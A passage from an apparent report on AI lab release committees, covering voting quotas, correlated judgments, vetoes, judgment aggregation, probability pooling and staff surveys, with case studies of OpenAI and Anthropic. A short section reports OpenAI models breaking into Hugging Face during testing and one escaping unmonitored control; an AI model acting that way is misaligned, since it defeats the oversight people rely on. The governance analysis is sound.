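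The quota rises slowly with the stakes. A loss 999 times the benefit requires seven votes, and a loss 9,999 times the benefit requires eight. The committee has to be unanimous only when the loss reaches about 150,000 times the benefit. Less competent members also raise the quota. If competence were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the original ratio of 99 would require eight votes.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) worked out the general theory behind this calculation, for members who share a goal but differ in ability, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. When the two options are symmetric and members vote independently, the best rule is a weighted majority in which each member's weight is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that the member is right (restated in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*). By this rule, a member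 who is right 90% of the time outweighs five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, but not six. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best special majority from the group's size, its ability and its initial bias towards the status quo.

*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalises these results with a rule that allows for unequal prior odds, errors that are not equally bad, and members who are better at recognising safe models than unsafe ones, or the reverse. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves the rule again. Unequal skill can change the quota considerably. Suppose each member approves 95% of safe models but catches only 60% of unsafe ones. A vote for release then multiplies the odds that the model is safe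 by about 2.4, while a vote to hold divides them by 12. One objection now outweighs two approvals, so the quota in the example rises from six to eight.

A lab can rarely estimate committee members' abilities well enough to weight their votes differently. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that equal votes are also the natural choice when the rule must be written before the members are known. A lab can more easily find out whether its committee as a whole is lenient, for example by mixing old or invented cases with known answers into its work, and raise the quota if it is.

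### When no quota is high enough

All of this assumes that members err independently. If they all rely on the shared reports from the earlier worked example, which mislead one time in ten, even a unanimous vote of all nine members raises the odds only to about 81 to 1. The lab needs 99 to 1, so no quota can justify the release.

Independent evidence can raise the odds further. A second set of tests that is right only 56% of the time, but fails for different reasons than the first, would raise the odds from 81 to 1 to about 103 to 1 if it also favoured release. A second set as reliable as the first would raise them to more than 700 to 1. The rules for such a release should therefore require favourable evidence from a second source as well as a number of votes. If the lab had required only a unanimous vote, it would have released the model on insufficient evidence whenever all nine members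 agreed.

Weaker correlation changes the best quota but does not rule out a release. In 2011 Kaniovski and Zaigraev showed that, if all members are equally competent and every pair of votes has the same correlation, there is a correlation-robust quota, at which the probability of a correct verdict does not depend on the correlation. Positive correlation makes a correct verdict less likely below this quota and more likely above it. Their model, which Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) extend in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, assumes that votes depend on one another only in pairs. The robust quota is then 1 + (n − 1)p, where p is each member's competence, or 7.4 votes for nine members with a competence of 0.8.

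A robust quota protects a committee that doesn't know how correlated its members are against only one of the two errors. With a quota of seven or eight, the share of safe models the committee approves hardly depends on correlation, or even rises with it. But the share of unsafe models it approves rises with correlation at every quota from three upwards. With a quota of six in the example, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the share of unsafe models approved from 0.3% to 1.7%, and the share of safe models held from 8.6% to 18%. A quota of seven then becomes slightly better than six. Kaniovski and Zaigraev also found that a robust quota may produce fewer correct verdicts than a simple majority, so robustness alone is no reason to choose it.

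Their model is also limited to weak dependence. Kaniovski and Zaigraev explain that the correlation it can represent shrinks towards zero as the committee grows, so it cannot represent a large committee misled by one bad report. A lab that expects only mild correlation can reasonably add a vote to the quota.

### Unanimity and strategic voting

If every member must vote for release, every member has a veto. The table shows that if members vote honestly, the committee releases almost no unsafe models but also holds back 87% of the safe ones. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argued that people who think carefully would not vote honestly under such a rule, and that juries that must be unanimous may therefore convict more innocent people.

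Their argument, applied to a release, assumes nine members who want the same outcome and agree on how bad a wrong decision would be. Each judges the model privately, and their errors are independent. They vote simultaneously, without discussion. Because each member cares about the result, they consider only the case where their own vote would change it. Under unanimity, that happens only when the other eight have all voted for release. If those eight voted honestly, the odds that the model is safe are about 147,000 to 1, even after allowing for the ninth member's own doubts, so a ninth member who thinks the model is unsafe should still vote for release.

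All nine can reason in this way, and if all of them ignored their doubts, the votes would contain no information. In the stable outcome, or equilibrium, doubters vote for release just often enough that a doubter would be indifferent between releasing and holding the model if the other eight approved. In the example, doubters vote for release 44% of the time. The committee then releases 0.5% of unsafe models and holds 66% of safe ones, so it does worse on both counts than a committee that votes honestly with a quota of six. Adding members increases the share of unsafe models released, from 0.35% with five members to 0.49% with nine, and the share approaches 0.64% as the committee grows.

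A theorem that Austen-Smith and Banks published in 1996 suggests that choosing the right quota removes members' reason to vote against their own judgment. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich summarise it, when members are equally competent, honest voting is rational if and only if the quota is the one that works best when everyone votes honestly. In the example, with a quota of six, a doubter's vote matters only if five of the others favour release and three oppose it. Adding the doubter's own judgment makes it five against four, which means odds of 36 to 1, so the doubter should vote to hold, as that judgment recommends.

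Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that this holds only partly when members differ in ability, because even the best equal-vote quota may give the least competent member a reason to vote against their own judgment. In one example, a two-person committee has an expert who is always right and a colleague who is almost always right, and ties go to the slightly more probable state of the world. If the colleague always votes for the less probable state, the expert's vote decides every case and the committee never errs. This works because only the colleague votes strategically. If everyone on a committee does, the result may be worse than if nobody does.

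Peter Coughlan objected to a different premise, that jurors don't communicate before voting. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000), he added limited communication to the model and, separately, the possibility of a mistrial. In each version he found conditions under which jurors vote sincerely. The mistrial argument doesn't transfer well to releases. In 49 US states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it is hung (Povilonis, 2026). A juror's vote therefore also matters when all the others want to acquit, which weakens the one-sided inference. On a deployment committee where hold is the default, a single vote for release among eight objections doesn't change the outcome.

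The argument about talk applies more directly. Suppose the nine members first take a straw poll and answer honestly. They then all know how many favour release, and since they agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be, they all draw the same conclusion. If six or more favour release, everyone votes for it, and otherwise everyone votes to hold. A unanimity rule then gives the same results as a quota of six.

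However, honesty in the poll depends on members having similar values. A member who thinks odds of 9 to 1 are good enough may claim to favour release in order to win over colleagues who insist on 99 to 1. This is another reason to settle the ratio of L to B beforehand.

### What happens when people vote under these rules

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on volunteers in a laboratory. Each "jury" of three or six people was given a jar of mostly red or mostly blue balls and had to say which it was. Each juror privately drew one ball, which matched the jar's main color 70% of the time. Some juries voted by majority rule and others needed unanimity to "convict", and some took a straw poll first.

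Many jurors did vote strategically. When conviction required unanimity and there was no straw poll, jurors whose ball pointed to innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in juries of three and 48% in juries of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction. If a lab required unanimity to release a model, stray votes would likewise block some unsafe releases, but they would also block many safe ones.

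In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011), discussion made more difference than the voting rule. The study compared a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, both in groups whose members had common interests and in groups whose members had conflicting ones. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, much as the theory of strategic voting predicts. When members could talk before they voted, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule.

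These results are encouraging for a committee that meets and talks, but participants in that experiment could talk easily. Seral had groups of five judge the contents of a box and made some of them pay to communicate. When they had to pay, the voting rules again produced different results. At an AI lab, a shortage of time limits discussion in the days before a launch, so the quota matters most when the committee is in a hurry.

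A higher quota may also lead members to examine the evidence for longer. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that keeps collecting information until enough members vote to stop. In this model, rules closer to unanimity produce longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while impatient members can do more harm under majority rule. On a committee of nine with a quota of five, five members who want to meet a launch date can end the inquiry even if the other four still have questions. But Timothy Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". He also cautions that the 1998 model is abstract and leaves out deliberation, and he does not offer it as a recommendation for reform.

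Requiring unanimity has another weakness if someone may have put pressure on the whole committee, because a committee pressured into approving a model would also vote unanimously. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. A verdict with some dissent may deserve more trust because it is easier to tell apart from the verdict of a captured panel. Suppose there is a 5% chance that management has persuaded all nine members to approve a model whatever they think of it, and that they otherwise judge independently. The odds that approval is right are then only about 32 to 1 after a nine-to-nil vote, but 147,000 to 1 after an eight-to-one vote, which rules out complete capture. The numbers are extreme because the example allows only total capture or none.

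### A veto for one person

A lab could keep a moderate quota and give one member, such as the head of safety, a veto. If that person reads the same reports as everyone else and is no better at judging them, the veto is not worth adding. With nine independent members and the quota of six, it reduces the share of unsafe models released from 0.31% to 0.21%, but nearly triples the share of safe models held, from 8.6% to 25%. The objector in the example would have to be right more than 99.98% of the time for one objection to outweigh eight independent approvals.

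The case for a veto is much stronger if its holder has separate evidence. Suppose the other eight members share reports that mislead one time in ten, and the lab requires odds of at least 49 to 1 that a model is safe before releasing it. Their unanimous approval produces odds of 81 to 1, which is enough for release. But if a tester with an independent method, who is right 70% of the time, objects, the odds fall to 35 to 1 and the lab should hold the model. Even a fairly unreliable tester can rightly overrule eight colleagues who rely on the same reports, because each of their votes adds little to the others.

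A veto may also change who gets the job, because executives have a reason to choose someone who is unlikely to use it. If they do, the lab may be worse off than with a stronger adviser who can only persuade. For example, an adviser who notices 80% of unsafe models and wins the argument half the time stops 40% of them, while a compliant veto holder who notices 30% stops at most 30%. This objection is serious at a company like OpenAI, whose leadership picks its own safety advisers.

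The objection is mainly about how the veto holder is appointed, so a lab can answer it by changing who makes the appointment. The board, or a body with no stake in the launch, could appoint the holder for a fixed term and keep the power to remove them. A written duty to give reasons would discourage careless vetoes. The holder should also be able to lift the veto as soon as the missing evidence arrives, since a veto that nobody can lift does far more harm than a week of further testing.

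### Votes that only advise

A quota is binding only if the lab withholds the model when votes for release fall short of it. At OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group only advises, a quota would at most determine the wording of the group's recommendation. The chief executive could still apply a different threshold.

An advisory committee should therefore send the chief executive the vote count as well as the verdict. In the example with nine independent members, a six-to-three vote for release means the odds are 576 to 1 that the model is safe, and a unanimous vote for release means they are more than two million to one, but the chief executive would receive both as "release". A verdict of "hold" leaves out even more. If the chief executive knows only that fewer than six members voted for release, the model is more likely unsafe than safe. If the chief executive knows that exactly five did,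 the odds are 36 to 1 that the model is safe, and one more good test might be enough to justify release.

Members may also vote differently when the vote is only advice. A member who expects the chief executive to disregard mild concerns has a reason to exaggerate them, and one who expects any objection to stop the launch has a reason to keep quiet. Publishing the threshold inside the company before the vote would reduce both temptations, if the chief executive keeps to it.

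Another option is to make the vote binding in one direction. The chief executive could hold a model that the committee approved, but could not release one that fell short of the quota. The chief executive would still be answerable for every release and would lose only the power to override a hold. OpenAI would have to change the clause that lets its leadership decide without the group. An exception would be reasonable for urgent fixes to a model already in use, but not for a launch.

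### Why one approval should not be enough

Even a strict quota fails if someone can release a model without the committee's approval. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers a group whose members can each take an action alone. All of them mean well, but each estimates the action's value with some error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile. The group therefore acts too often, even if no one is biased, and the problem grows with the number of people who can act.

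The curse arises in release decisions when one vote is enough to release a model. A single person with a competence of 0.8 would release an unsafe model 20% of the time. If any of three such people can release it independently, the chance rises to 49%, and with nine people it is 87%. In the running example, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 that a model only one of the nine would approve is unsafe. If everyone must approve, the most pessimistic member blocks most safe models.

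Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position talk to one another before acting, or defer to a rule the group could accept. They also suggest that each person consider what being the one to act would imply. If the others have seen similar evidence and held back, that is a reason to doubt one's own favourable estimate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's juror also reasons from the others' votes, but that reasoning leads the juror to dismiss a useful doubt instead of tempering optimism.

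A model may get several chances at approval if the rules let the chief executive name more than one delegate, or let the heads of different products each approve a launch. It also gets several chances if a team whose request has failed takes it to another executive, or resubmits it unchanged until the committee's membership or mood is more favourable. If an unsafe model has a 2% chance of passing each review, and errors in different reviews are independent, it has an 18% chance of passing at least one of ten reviews. A lab can prevent these repeated attempts by sending every request for the same model to the same committee, with the earlier vote attached, and by refusing to reconsider it until there is new evidence or a changed safeguard.

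## Asking for verdicts, reasons or probabilities

The quotas above apply to votes on whether to release or hold a model. A committee could instead vote on each reason for release, or ask members how likely it is that the model is unsafe. The same members, with the same opinions, may then reach a different decision.

### Voting on the grounds or on the verdict

Suppose a lab releases a model if either its capability is below the danger threshold or its safeguards are sufficient, which is roughly OpenAI's rule. Three committee members disagree about a model.

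| Member | Capability below threshold? | Safeguards suffice? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each member applies the rule correctly, and the committee votes two to one for release. But a majority rejects each of the only two grounds that could justify release.

This is the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed it in courts, where several judges must agree on a verdict and ideally on the reasons for it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits their 1986 work, mentions versions from 1952 and 1922, and dates the first mathematical treatment to Christian List and Philip Pettit in 2002. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee consistent answers to every question if it accepts any consistent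 set of opinions and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

A committee can avoid this problem by giving up one of those demands. Under the premise-based procedure, as *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) defines it, members vote on each ground and the verdict follows from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the verdict. In the example, the committee would hold the model under the first procedure and release it under the second.

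Whether it is stricter to vote on the verdict or on the grounds depends on whether the rule requires both grounds or only one. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when a verdict requires both grounds, any verdict that passes a direct vote also passes a vote on the grounds. The reverse holds when either ground is enough. If most members accept one ground, they must also favour release, so a model that passes a vote on the grounds always passes a direct vote. Voting on the grounds is therefore more cautious for the lab's rule, which requires only one.

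The difference can be large. The table below, calculated for this report, assumes nine members who are each right 80% of the time about each ground, with independent errors. One model in ten is unsafe, meaning both grounds are false. The other nine are safe, and exactly one ground is true for each. As in the earlier example, the harm from releasing an unsafe model is 99 times the benefit B of releasing a safe one.

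| Votes required, of nine | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Average value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on the verdict | 19% | 0.7% | −0.98B |
| 7 on the verdict | 1.3% | 16% | 0.62B |
| 5 on either ground | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.50B |
| 6 on either ground | 0.6% | 8.5% | 0.76B |

Deciding the verdict by simple majority is worse here than never releasing anything. When a model is unsafe, each member can wrongly accept either of two grounds for release, and accepts at least one 36% of the time. Requiring seven votes for release fixes most of this problem, but voting on the grounds instead, with a quota of six, works even better.

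The committee could also take both votes and compare them. In this example, when a majority favours release but rejects both grounds, the model is unsafe 59% of the time, compared with 10% before anyone voted. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to delay release and find out where members disagree.

Both procedures have drawbacks. Voting only on the verdict leaves the committee without a collective view on the grounds. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) considers this perhaps sufficient in law but unacceptable for judgment aggregation in general. The missing view is awkward for OpenAI, which has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning and to publishing its own reasons for major deployments. After a vote like the one among A, B and C, OpenAI could only honestly report that the committee had no shared reason.

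Voting on the grounds can produce a verdict that most members oppose, which may be hard to defend to the two who wanted release. It also gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs. If A claims that the safeguards suffice, that ground passes by two votes to one and A gets the release A wanted. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a separate ground. Splitting "the safeguards suffice" into two questions, one about malicious users and one about a misaligned model, may change the verdict even if no member changes their mind.

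These objections matter less than the risk of releasing a model for reasons most members reject. When any one of several grounds is enough for release, the committee should vote on each ground. When release requires every condition to be met, voting directly on the verdict is stricter than voting on each condition, and the choice between the two methods is closer. With the same invented figures, if every unsafe model fails exactly one of two conditions, simple majority votes on the conditions are worth 0.68B and a simple majority vote on the verdict is worth 0.66B.

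### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a few words joining two conditions caused a public dispute about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the launch, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But OpenAI could not rule it out, because the model had passed the preset levels on all three of the company's cyber tests.

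The dispute was over whether a High rating alone required OpenAI to have safeguards against a misaligned model when its own staff used the model on a large scale. The Preparedness Framework lists thresholds, risks and required safeguards in separate columns of a table. OpenAI requires these misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability, with no condition about autonomy. But in the risks column, it describes the danger of a model escaping the company's controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

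The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the requirement literally. It held that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards, so OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore possibly California's SB 53. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

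The text better supports the watchdog's reading. In the same column, OpenAI limited some safeguards to external deployment and others to large-scale internal deployment, so it wrote conditions there when it wanted them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, adds that two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, also found the language unambiguous. OpenAI's reading better fits the purpose of the safeguards, which address a danger that the framework describes only for models with both abilities. But if a lab explains what it meant only when it launches a model, people may suspect that it chose the convenient interpretation.

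Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and used substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitutes had shown no such autonomy and that internal experts, "including from our Safety Advisory Group", had confirmed the result.

The published evidence was mixed. The security lab Irregular found that the model solved none of its challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

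OpenAI also applied a different burden of proof to each condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and as lacking long-range autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it. If it had assumed that both conditions held unless it could rule them out, the safeguards might well have been necessary on either reading. But OpenAI was monitoring internal use only after the fact, which by its own account would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

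It is unclear from OpenAI's statement whether the Safety Advisory Group voted, or on what. Its members may have judged only whether the model was autonomous, or also whether the framework required both conditions. How the questions were put could have affected the result. Suppose that two of three members think a model is High, and two think it is autonomous, but only one thinks both. If they voted on each condition separately, both would win a majority and the extra safeguards would be required, but a single vote on whether the safeguards are necessary would fail. Nothing public suggests that the group was split in this way, but a record of the members' separate answers would have shown whether it was.

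The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). These models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't settle what that model could do in February. But it does show that OpenAI could misjudge this kind of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

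A committee can prevent much of this by agreeing on the rule before it sees the results. For each requirement, it should write down whether all the conditions must be met or just one, and whether doubt about a condition counts as meeting it. If members discover an ambiguity later, they should apply the stricter reading to the model under review and change the wording for the next one. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

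### Combining probabilities

A vote also hides how sure members are. If the limit is a 1% chance that a model is unsafe, a member who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 0.9% both vote for release, although the second sees nine times the risk.

Suppose five members put the chance that a model is unsafe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%. If each votes for release when their estimate is below 1%, the committee votes three to two for release. It could instead combine the five numbers in several ways.

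- The median is the middle estimate.
- A linear pool is the average of the probabilities, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to one.
- A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. The pooled odds are the product of each member's odds raised to the power of that member's weight.
- Extremizing moves a pooled estimate further from 50%, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than one.

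| Method, with equal weights | Chance that the model is unsafe | Verdict at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5% | Release |
| Linear pool | 4.6% | Hold |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.87% | Release |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 0.08% | Release |

The highest result is more than fifty times the lowest, so a chair allowed to pick the method after seeing the estimates could often decide the verdict.

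The right method depends on why members disagree. If they have five different theories of how the model behaves, and the lab has no idea which is correct, the linear pool is right, because a one-in-five chance that the pessimist's theory is true already adds four percentage points to the combined probability. If they are making small, random errors in reading the same evidence, the logarithmic pool or the median is better, because it keeps one bad reading from dominating the result.

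Extremizing, which moves the combined estimate further from 50%, makes sense when members have separate evidence. Suppose two members each start from a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and each runs an independent test that lowers it to 1%. Together, the tests lower it to about 0.09%. If both members read the same test, the combined estimate is still 1%. A deployment committee mostly shares its evidence, and its effective number of members is small, so it should not extremize. For a rare danger, extremizing also always favours release, because it moves the estimate towards zero.

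Each pool can also give one person too much power. In a linear pool of five with a limit of 1%, any member who reports more than 5% can block the release alone. In a logarithmic pool, a member who reports a chance of zero forces the result to zero, whatever the others think. The linear pool is the better default for a release, since averaging away a correct warning is the worse mistake. But the member at 20% should have to explain the figure. That member may have misunderstood the question, or may know about a faulty test, in which case the others should revise their estimates.

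### Weighting experts and letting them revise

Equal weights waste information if some members are much better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the "classical model" to measure how well experts judge. Experts first answer "seed" questions about quantities that the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a value they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

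Cooke scores experts on statistical accuracy and information. For an expert to be statistically accurate over 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below their lowest value, nine between their lowest and middle values, nine between their middle and highest values, and one above their highest value. The information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight.

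Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and information. They did better because they gave narrower ranges, while equal weights had higher statistical accuracy on the questions held back for the check. This is a reason for a deployment committee to be cautious about performance weights, since a range that leaves out the truth is more dangerous than one that is too wide.

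A lab could write seed questions about things it will soon learn, such as how many hours outside testers will need to defeat a safeguard, but not about catastrophes. If a member says each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the lab would need 299 releases without one to reject that estimate at the usual 95% confidence level. Good answers to the seed questions are some evidence of judgment, but skill at predicting next month's test results may not carry over to events that have never happened.

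Other methods improve the estimates instead of the weights. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In the experiments that Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple pooling of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

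The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds open discussion. Members research a question and privately give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. They then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to exchange evidence and to clear up different readings of the question. Each member then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without asking members to agree.

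Victoria Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. A deployment committee could copy this procedure in an afternoon. But nobody can yet check whether it works as well for one-in-ten-thousand risks, because the evidence comes from questions that were resolved within months.

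### What experts estimate about AI risk

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one random group when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another when machines could fully automate every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

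More specific questions can give a committee more useful answers. In 2025 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% in a scenario where an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Adding stronger safeguards on models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA to that scenario lowered the estimate to 0.4%.

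This format suits a deployment committee because it separates the danger of a capability from the effect of safeguards. However, most of the experts in the study wrongly expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030. When the institute's partners ran the test, they found that an OpenAI model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts' error about something that could be checked is a reason for caution about their estimates of the deaths that might follow. Committees should therefore ask for conditional estimates of this kind, but use tests for any question that tests can answer.

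### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's control. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

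METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this evidence with access to the survey questions. According to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who thought the chance was 0.1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%.

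Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, though Anthropic thought it clear that this person had been answering a different question. METR therefore objected to the statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

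Following up is sensible, since a Delphi round is partly meant to clear up misunderstandings. But Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them. METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

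The wording may have encouraged low answers as well. Anthropic used the survey's title to name the level it hoped to rule out, introduced the survey as one of its main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor and worried more that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

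The coarse scale was the survey's biggest problem. The original answers, five at 50% or above and eleven below, could average anywhere from 16% to 66%. After the follow-up, the average could still be anywhere from zero to about 53%, counting the unclear answer as unknown. The survey therefore could not show that the risk was very low, even if every respondent was honest and well informed.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence, after months of public use, of any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review but did not, and nothing in the review was redacted.

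METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, recording how long each person had used the model, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter their own percentage. A committee that uses such a survey should also send every respondent the same follow-up questions, whatever they answered first, and should see both the original and follow-up answers.

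## What central bank committees show about group decisions

No lab has published enough about its releases to show whether its committee judges better than its chief executive would alone. The closest evidence comes from monetary policy committees, the groups that set interest rates at central banks. They answer much the same question every few weeks, and outsiders can judge many of them against an official goal, such as the 2% inflation target that the British government sets for the Bank of England. The Bank publishes how each member voted, and the US Federal Reserve releases word-for-word transcripts of its meetings after five years.

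Few central banks publish their committees' votes. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Blinder, 2005) cites a survey in which 79 of 88 central banks set interest rates by committee, but only 36 of the 79 took formal votes and six published the results. Most of what researchers know about real votes therefore comes from a few banks.

Members of central bank committees see mostly the same evidence, as members of a deployment committee do. On the Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), nineteen participants receive the same staff briefing and discuss it before the twelve voting members decide, according to *Reading the Room with AI* (2026).

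### Types of monetary policy committee

Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, classifies committees by how much their members have to agree. On an individualistic committee, members argue, vote for the policy they prefer and accept the majority's decision. The Bank of England's nine-member committee works this way. In 2005 Blinder estimated that about a tenth of its decisions split five to four, and by 2008 a majority had outvoted even the governor, Mervyn King.

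Members of a collegial committee settle on a common position and defend it in public. Blinder calls a committee genuinely collegial when its members reach that position by compromising in private, as they do on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the euro area. On an autocratically collegial committee, the chair more or less decides the consensus, as Alan Greenspan did at the FOMC until 2006.

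A vote therefore means different things on different committees. The FOMC met 51 times from 2000 to 2005 and recorded only seven dissenting votes. Yet *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues, 2025) describes members who often disagree, sometimes sharply, behind an appearance of unity, so a near-unanimous vote there is weak evidence that everyone agreed. A vote at the Bank of England is more informative, but its members used to find it so hard to agree on their reasons that they issued no statement with the decision. This was a practical version of the discursive dilemma, in which a majority supports a verdict but no majority supports any one argument for it.

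Blinder argues that central bank committees should speak with one voice mainly because financial markets need to predict future interest rates. A lab has no such audience for its release decisions, so it loses little by letting committee members disagree openly inside the company.

Some central banks leave the decision to one person. In 2005 the governor of New Zealand's central bank decided alone, advised by a committee that took recorded votes and kept minutes for internal use. This arrangement is the closest match to OpenAI's, and it shows that a purely advisory body can vote and keep records while one person still makes the decision.

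### Groups against individuals in the laboratory

Comparing real central banks can't show whether committees judge better than individuals, because each country faces different shocks and nobody sees what the governor would have done alone. In *Are two heads better than one?* (2005), Blinder and the economist John Morgan report two experiments that avoid these problems. In each, twenty groups of five Princeton students played the same game both individually and as a group.

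The first game used an electronic urn that started with equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and players had to say which. They could watch up to 40 draws before answering. A correct answer earned 60 points, but players lost a point for every draw between the change and their answer. Students were right 84.3% of the time alone and 89.3% of the time in groups.

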